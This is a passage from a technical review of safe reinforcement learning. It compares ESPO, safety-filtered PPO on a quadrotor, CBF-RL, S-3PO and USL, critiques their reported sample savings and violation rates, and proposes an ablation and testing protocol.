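ESPO, the algorithm in *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation*, changes the amount of data as well as the update. It takes its three modes (reward only, both together, cost only) from PCRPO. It then sets the size of the next batch from the angle between r, the direction that increases reward, and q, the direction that reduces cost:

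next batch = X·(1 + ζ⁺) if the angle is more than 90 degrees
next batch = X·(1 + ζ⁻) otherwise

X is the default batch size, ζ⁺ is zero or positive, and ζ⁻ is zero or negative. With X = 20,000, ζ⁺ = 0.1 and ζ⁻ = −0.4, ESPO uses a batch of 22,000 steps when the reward and cost gradients conflict and 12,000 when they agree. In the reward-only and cost-only modes, ESPO follows a single gradient, so it treats the update as free of conflict and uses the smaller batch.

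Both decisions concern the whole policy, because they depend on its average cost and on the gradients of total return and total cost. ESPO's results are therefore evidence only about switching update rules for the policy as a whole.

The researchers compared ESPO with CRPO and PCRPO on three simulated robot tasks. On two other tasks, they compared it with projection-based PCPO, PPO with a learned multiplier, and CUP, another constrained method. They ran every method for 500 updates and used at least three random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run) in each experiment.

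| Task | Steps used by ESPO | Steps used by each other method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 5.7 million | 8 million | 29% |
| Walker | 6.2 million | 8 million | 23% |
| Humanoid standing up | 5.1 million | 8 million | 36% |
| Hopper with a speed limit | 7.3 million | 10 million | 27% |
| Ant with a speed limit | 7.6 million | 10 million | 24% |

ESPO stayed within its cost limits. It also earned more reward than the other methods, except on the standing-up task, where PCRPO earned about as much. Training was faster too. On Walker, ESPO took 58 minutes, 18 per cent less than the 71 minutes CRPO took.

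These savings count the steps in 500 updates, whether or not a method had already reached its final return, so they don't measure sample efficiency as defined above. If CRPO levelled off after 4 million steps, for example, the table would still list 8 million. Part of the saving also follows directly from the settings. On Walker and the standing-up task, ζ⁺ was 0 and ζ⁻ was −0.5, so ESPO never collected more than the default 16,000 steps for an update and often collected half that. It averaged 10,200 on the standing-up task. The experiments lack the obvious control, PCRPO with a fixed batch of 10,200 steps, so it is hard to tell whether the conflict signal helped or the default batch was too large.

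Not every task used all three modes either. The Walker settings removed the cost-only mode and the Reacher settings removed the reward-only mode.

The theory shows that ESPO and PCRPO converge at the same rate as CRPO in problems with finitely many states and actions. It also shows that, with suitably chosen weights on the reward and cost gradients, a policy whose cost has fallen below the upper edge of the band stays below it, so every later update aims at least partly at reward. The experiment on the standing-up task fits this result. Of its 500 updates, ESPO made 298 for reward alone, 199 for both objectives and 3 for cost alone, whereas CRPO made 178 for reward and 322 for cost.

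The third result is a proof that ESPO can reach any required accuracy with fewer samples than the same algorithm with a fixed batch size. In the error bound, a critic's error counts for more during a conflict. If it counts 1.5 times as much, adding 1,000 samples to a conflicting update lowers the bound as much as adding 1,500 to an update without conflict. The learner can therefore add 1,000 samples to the first and remove 1,500 from the second without raising the bound, which saves 500 samples.

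This support is weaker than it appears, partly because the proof assumes that the critic's error falls linearly as the batch grows. Sampling error is usually inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so halving a batch raises the error by about 41 per cent, and extra samples reduce it less when the batch is already large. The trade also needs larger batches during conflicts, which the Walker and standing-up experiments never used. As printed, the weight on the error is 1 + cos θ·|q|/|r|, where θ is the angle between the directions. The cosine is negative during a conflict, so this weight would be below 1 and the trade would use more samples than it saves. The update formula suggests that the plus sign should be a minus.

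### Training a quadrotor with its filter on

*Safety Filtering While Training* tests a form of switching at the level of single actions. The study starts from ordinary PPO and makes up to three changes to training:

1. A predictive filter replaces unsafe actions.
2. The reward includes a penalty proportional to the squared correction.
3. Every episode starts in a state from which the filter can find a safe plan.

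The main task was a simulated flight along a figure of eight, with a maximum return of 250. The permitted region was slightly smaller than the figure, so a policy that followed the path perfectly would break the position limits. The researchers trained each version with five seeds and tested it from 100 safe starting points, with the filter on unless stated otherwise.

The experiments covered all eight combinations of the filter, safe starts and the correction penalty. The filter reduced violations during training the most, and brought them close to zero when combined with safe starts. Safe starts made learning much faster and raised the final return. The correction penalty reduced violations, made the control smoother and also raised the return. The full combination had the highest return and the fewest training violations. But its faster learning can't all be credited to switching, because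 safe starts aren't an update rule and a designer could add them to a method that never switches.

That version passed a return of 200 with 2.5 times fewer environment steps than ordinary PPO. This is close to a proper measurement of sample efficiency, because the filter prevented all violations in the final tests. However, each training step took about five times as long, so reaching that return would have taken roughly twice the computing time. The slowdown depends on what else the computer has to do. In a more detailed simulator, which also ran the drone's internal software, the filter added only about 14 per cent to the time for each step.

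The size of the correction penalty hardly affected training violations but had a large effect on the raw policy.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 82.8% |
| PPO, 0.1 per violation | 210 | 222 | 67.0% |
| All three changes, correction weight 1 | 214 | 31 | 0.22% |
| All three changes, correction weight 10 | 211 | 211 | 0.22% |
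| All three changes, correction weight 100 | 202 | 202 | 0.22% |

With a weight of 1, the policy depended on the filter so heavily that removing it cut the return from 214 to 31. A weight of 10 prevented this drop but lowered the return with the filter on by 3 points, and the return without the filter still varied widely. All the policies broke some constraints without the filter, though higher penalties reduced the number of violations. The few violations that remained during training came from the filter itself, which the researchers had allowed to relax its constraints slightly so that it could always find a plan.

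The final return was only about 2 per cent higher than that of the best ordinary PPO, and the standard deviation of each return was around 14 points. Smoother control was a clearer benefit. Motor commands can jump back and forth when a policy keeps proposing actions that the filter rejects. Their measured rate of change fell from 16.4 for PPO without a penalty to 7.5 with all three changes and a correction weight of 1. PPO with a penalty of 1 per violation was smoother still, at 3.2, but had a lower return.

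The physical tests used a small Crazyflie drone. The researchers trained the policies in simulation, with randomly varied dynamics, and then flew each one five times. Out of a maximum of 375, the return was 264 for PPO without a penalty, 312 for PPO with a penalty of 1 per violation, and 316 for the full version with a correction weight of 1. Most of the improvement came from penalising unsafe behaviour, and the filter added little to the return. It had a larger effect on training, where violations fell from 14.3 per cent of steps with the ordinary penalty to 6.3 per cent with the full version. The flights are good evidence that the finished system works on a real drone, but they don't test whether a real drone could learn safely, because all the training took place in simulation.

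### What remains when the filter goes

Some robots can't run a filter in use, either because it is too slow or because it needs measurements that are available only in a simulator. CBF-RL, the method that Yang and colleagues tested on a humanoid, is meant for this case. During training, a barrier filter corrects each action, and the reward gains a safety term with two parts:

min(margin, 0) + exp(−|u − x|²/σ²) − 1

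Here u is the proposed action and x is the executed action. The margin measures how much the proposal satisfies the barrier condition by, so it is negative for an unsafe proposal. The second part falls from 0 towards −1 as the correction grows.

The two parts complement each other. Suppose the vehicle is 0.5 metres from the wall, the filter allows a speed of at most 0.5, and σ is 0.5. A proposal of 1.5 scores −1 on the first part and −0.98 on the second, while a proposal of 0.6 scores −0.1 and −0.04. Far from the safe action, the second part is nearly flat and gives the policy little guidance, but the first still improves by 1 for every unit of speed removed. Close to the safe action, the second part also has a clear slope.

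Yang and colleagues first used a flat world with obstacles, where a simulated agent had to reach a goal without touching anything. They trained four versions and tested them in 1,000 random layouts. The last column shows the results when random disturbances affected the agent's movement in both training and testing.

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter | Without filter, disturbed |
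|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% | 91.7% |
| Safety reward only | | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% | |
| Neither | | 51.4% | |

Training with the filter alone produced a raw policy that was worse than one trained with no protection. The shielded Snake agents also did worse than an unshielded agent once their shield was turned off. These results are a strong reason not to train with a filter and then simply remove it.

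Nearly all of the raw policy's improvement in safety came from the safety reward. Without disturbances, adding the filter raised success by only 0.8 percentage points, less than the test's sampling error. With disturbances, the difference was 4.1 points, about three standard errors. This is reasonable evidence that exposure to corrections helps under uncertainty, but there is no figure for variation between training runs, and one unlucky run could account for a gap of this size. Both versions trained with the filter also avoided violations during training and learned faster.

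The humanoid tests used a Unitree G1 robot. One barrier kept its body away from obstacles and another kept its swinging foot clear of the next step. The trained robot steered around obstacles even when an operator's command would have driven it into them, and it climbed stairs up to 0.3 metres high. A policy trained without the filter and safety reward caught its feet on the high stairs and stumbled. These trials show that a large policy, once trained, can work on a real robot without a filter. The paper describes successful and unsuccessful runs but doesn't count them, so it gives no failure rate. The robot also never ran the versions with only the filter or only the reward.

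Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learn With Imagination*, train for removal more directly. Their algorithm, S-3PO, also runs a filter during training, but it measures how dangerous the blocked action would have been instead of how much the filter changed it. A simulator predicts the next state twice, once for the proposed action u and once for the safe replacement x. With φ as a danger index, the "imaginary cost" is:

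φ(state after u) − φ(state after x)

If the vehicle is 0.5 metres from the wall, a proposed speed of 1.5 would put it 1 metre beyond the wall, and the replacement speed would leave it at the wall. If φ is minus the distance, the imaginary cost is 1, which here equals the correction to the speed. The cost and the correction can differ widely when an action's effect depends on the state. Changing a car's heading by 5 degrees moves it about 0.4 metres sideways in one second at 5 metres per second, but 1.7 metres at 20 metres per second. A penalty on the correction would be the same for both changes.

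S-3PO then uses a CPO-style update to keep each episode's largest imaginary cost at zero on average. Unlike the filter, which acts on single actions, this constraint applies to the whole policy.

The central lemma connects training with the filter to use without it. If a trajectory with the filter on has no imaginary cost, the filter never changed an action, so the same policy follows exactly the same path with the filter off. The reverse also holds. The lemma requires deterministic dynamics and a safe start, and it fails if the filter acts even once. If the filter still corrects one step in 1,000, independently of the other steps, about 63 per cent of 1,000-step episodes would contain at least one correction. With the filter off, not every action it would have corrected would cause harm, but the lemma no longer rules harm out, so a low correction rate is much weaker evidence of safety than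 a rate of zero.

In the experiments, simulated robots with two to ten control inputs had to reach goals among hazards or pillars. Most trained for 6 million steps. S-3PO had no violations during training, while the methods without a filter did. After every 30,000 steps, Sun and colleagues tested the current policy for 10,000 steps without the filter. By the end of training, S-3PO's average cost in these tests was close to zero, and its reward was similar to that of the other methods. On one task with four hazards, the imaginary cost led to fewer violations than a cost based on the size of the correction.

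These results are encouraging, but a test may have covered as few as ten episodes, since each lasted at most 1,000 steps. Even ten episodes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 26 per cent. The guarantee of safe training also requires that the simulator match the real dynamics exactly and that no more than one obstacle be close enough to matter at a time.

### An older comparison of methods that act on single states

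SafeRL-Kit is a set of safe learning algorithms built on the same off-policy learner, TD3, which makes them easier to compare. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, used it to run five methods on six tasks with five seeds each. Every unsafe step had a cost of 1, and the aim was a final policy with zero cost.

Four of the methods have appeared in earlier sections: a learned safety layer that projects each action, Recovery RL, a single learned multiplier, and FAC with its multiplier for each state. The fifth is their own, called USL. It trains the policy to maximise:

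Q(s, π(s)) − 5·max{0, Q_C(s, π(s)) − 0.1}

The second term is zero when the predicted cost is below 0.1, so the policy update then uses only the reward. Above 0.1, the update includes the cost gradient with a weight of 5. When the agent acts, USL also moves any action with a predicted cost above 0.1 towards lower cost, in up to 20 small steps. One threshold therefore governs a plain update, a penalised update and a filter, but USL has no update that learns from the corrected action.

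Each cell below gives the share of unsafe steps at the end of training, followed by the share over the whole of training.

| Method | Ant, speed limit | Drone, path tracking | Robot arm, pushing | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, no safety method | 95.3%, 62.6% | 48.4%, 42.2% | 12.6%, 12.4% | 3.8%, 6.2% |
| Safety layer | 12.7%, 8.0% | 18.8%, 39.4% | 6.3%, 12.9% | 2.6%, 4.0% |
| Recovery RL | 15.1%, 8.3% | 6.2%, 25.1% | 0.7%, 6.2% | 2.8%, 5.4% |
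| One multiplier | 27.2%, 8.0% | 5.8%, 12.2% | 6.3%, 10.4% | 1.9%, 2.3% |
| FAC | 1.1%, 1.9% | 6.3%, 11.9% | 3.5%, 4.3% | 0.7%, 1.3% |
| USL | 0.6%, 0.6% | 0.2%, 5.4% | 0.2%, 1.6% | 0.9%, 1.3% |

USL was the safest or close to it on all four tasks. FAC did much better than the single multiplier on the speed-limit task but slightly worse at path tracking, so letting the penalty vary by state wasn't enough by itself. Judging by the safety layer's results, correcting actions wasn't enough by itself either.

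A further test on the speed-limit task supports combining penalised training with action correction. The share of final steps that were unsafe was 5.1 per cent with penalised training alone, 38.9 per cent with action correction alone, and 0.6 per cent with both. Zhang and colleagues explain that the correction works well only when the proposed action is close to a safe one, which the penalised training ensures. The return fell from 1,016 with the penalty alone to 966 with both. USL also took five times as long as TD3 to choose an action, though it could still make 400 decisions per second.

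The people who designed the winning method also ran the tests, which weakens the comparison. Two comparisons from 2026, one testing SAC-ALaM and the other testing Tetteh and Fleming's state-level gate, were less favourable to a hard switch.

### The results side by side

The table below summarizes the main experiments. Cells are blank where there is no usable figure. The tasks differ too much to rank the results.

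| Method | Unit of switching | Prior model | Seeds | Samples | Training violations | Raw-policy violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPO | Whole policy | None | 3 or more | 5.1–7.6 million, others 8–10 million | | Average cost within limit |
| PPO with all three changes, simulated drone | Each action | Approximate dynamics with an error bound | 5 | 2.5 times fewer than PPO to reach a return of 200 | 0.22% of steps | Some at every penalty weight |
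| The same, physical drone | Each action | Approximate dynamics with an error bound | | | 2.7–11.9% of steps, in simulation | |
| CBF-RL, navigation | Each action | Simple dynamics and a barrier | | | None | 7.3% of tests failed |
| CBF-RL, humanoid | Each action | Simplified body model and barriers | | | | |
| S-3PO | Each action for the filter, whole policy for the update | Exact simulator | | 6 million on most tasks | None | Close to zero |
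| USL | Each state | None | 5 | | 0.6–5.4% of steps | |
| FAC, in SafeRL-Kit | Each state | None | 5 | | 1.3–11.9% of steps | 0.02–6.3% of steps |

Only the methods with a model of the dynamics brought training violations close to zero. The two model-free methods that switch by state still had to make mistakes to learn what was dangerous. There is less evidence on sample use. ESPO's reduction in samples comes from a policy-level switch with a changing batch size, and the drone's comes partly from safe starting states. Neither experiment isolates how much choosing an update rule for each state reduces sample use.

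### A test protocol

An experiment could isolate that effect by keeping everything else fixed. The engineer should choose the target return and cost limit before training and give every method the same number of environment steps, including any used to train a safety critic or recovery policy in advance. Steps that a filter simulates inside its own model do no harm but take computing time, so the engineer should report them separately. Each method also needs the same number of tuning runs, since a well-tuned penalty method can match a badly tuned switching method.

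To measure sample efficiency, the engineer pauses training at regular intervals and tests the policy on new episodes. Because a single good test may be luck, a sensible rule is to record the first step at which the policy meets both targets in three tests in a row, and to report runs that never do so as failures instead of dropping them from the average.

Several seeds are necessary because a method can work in most runs and fail badly in a few. If one training run in ten produces a dangerous policy, an experiment with five seeds has a 59 per cent chance of missing the problem, and one with ten seeds has a 35 per cent chance. A 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one such run requires 29 seeds. Few researchers can run that many for every variant, but they can report each run separately so that averaging doesn't hide a bad one.

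Next, the engineer removes one part of the method at a time and trains again from the start:

| Variant | Change | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Risky states get the plain reward update | Does the penalised update help? |
| No correction | The filter still acts, but the policy doesn't learn from it | Does learning from the filter help? |
| Penalty everywhere | Safe states also get the penalised update | Does leaving out the penalty in safe states save samples? |
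| Random bands | States get their bands at random, in the usual proportions | Does the danger score matter, or only the mix of updates? |
| One rule | All states get the same update, with a tuned penalty | Is switching worth the extra work? |

The last two are the most informative for a method that switches by state. If random bands work as well as real ones, the benefit comes from mixing gradients, not from knowing where the danger is. The filter should work the same way in every variant, including on states assigned a random band, so that the comparison doesn't mix a change in the updates with a change in the protection.

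Every finished policy needs testing both with its filter on and with it off, in a simulator if a failure could do damage. Both tests are necessary because the filter can hide differences between policies. In the CBF-RL navigation experiments, the filter-only policy did almost as well as the full version with the filter on, but 54 percentage points worse with it off.

The tests should also change the dynamics, for instance by adding weight, reducing friction or delaying the sensors. Suppose the example vehicle's wheels slip and it travels 10 per cent further than its commanded speed implies. A filter that allows any speed up to d then lets it hit the wall. With the stricter filter (α = 0.5), the vehicle covers at most 55 per cent of the remaining distance per step and stays safe. Without the slip, neither filter would have let the vehicle hit the wall. Increasing the change gradually until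 failures begin, as in the tests of RL-AR on altered patients, shows how much error the system can tolerate.

Finally, the number of test episodes limits what a perfect record can prove. Suppose a policy completes 300 independent episodes without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^300. The highest rate that would still produce it at least 5 per cent of the time satisfies:

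(1 − p)^300 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a policy completes 300 test episodes without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. When n is large, the upper limit after n episodes without a failure is roughly 3/n, so an engineer who needs to rule out a rate of 0.1 per cent has to run about 3,000 episodes without a failure. A single failure in 300 episodes raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

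The episodes must be independent, each with a fresh starting state and random disturbances. The engineer must also pick the policy before the test, because choosing the best of 20 saved policies by their results on these same 300 episodes would make a lucky one look safe. The count restarts at zero when the filter is off, when the dynamics change, or after another update.
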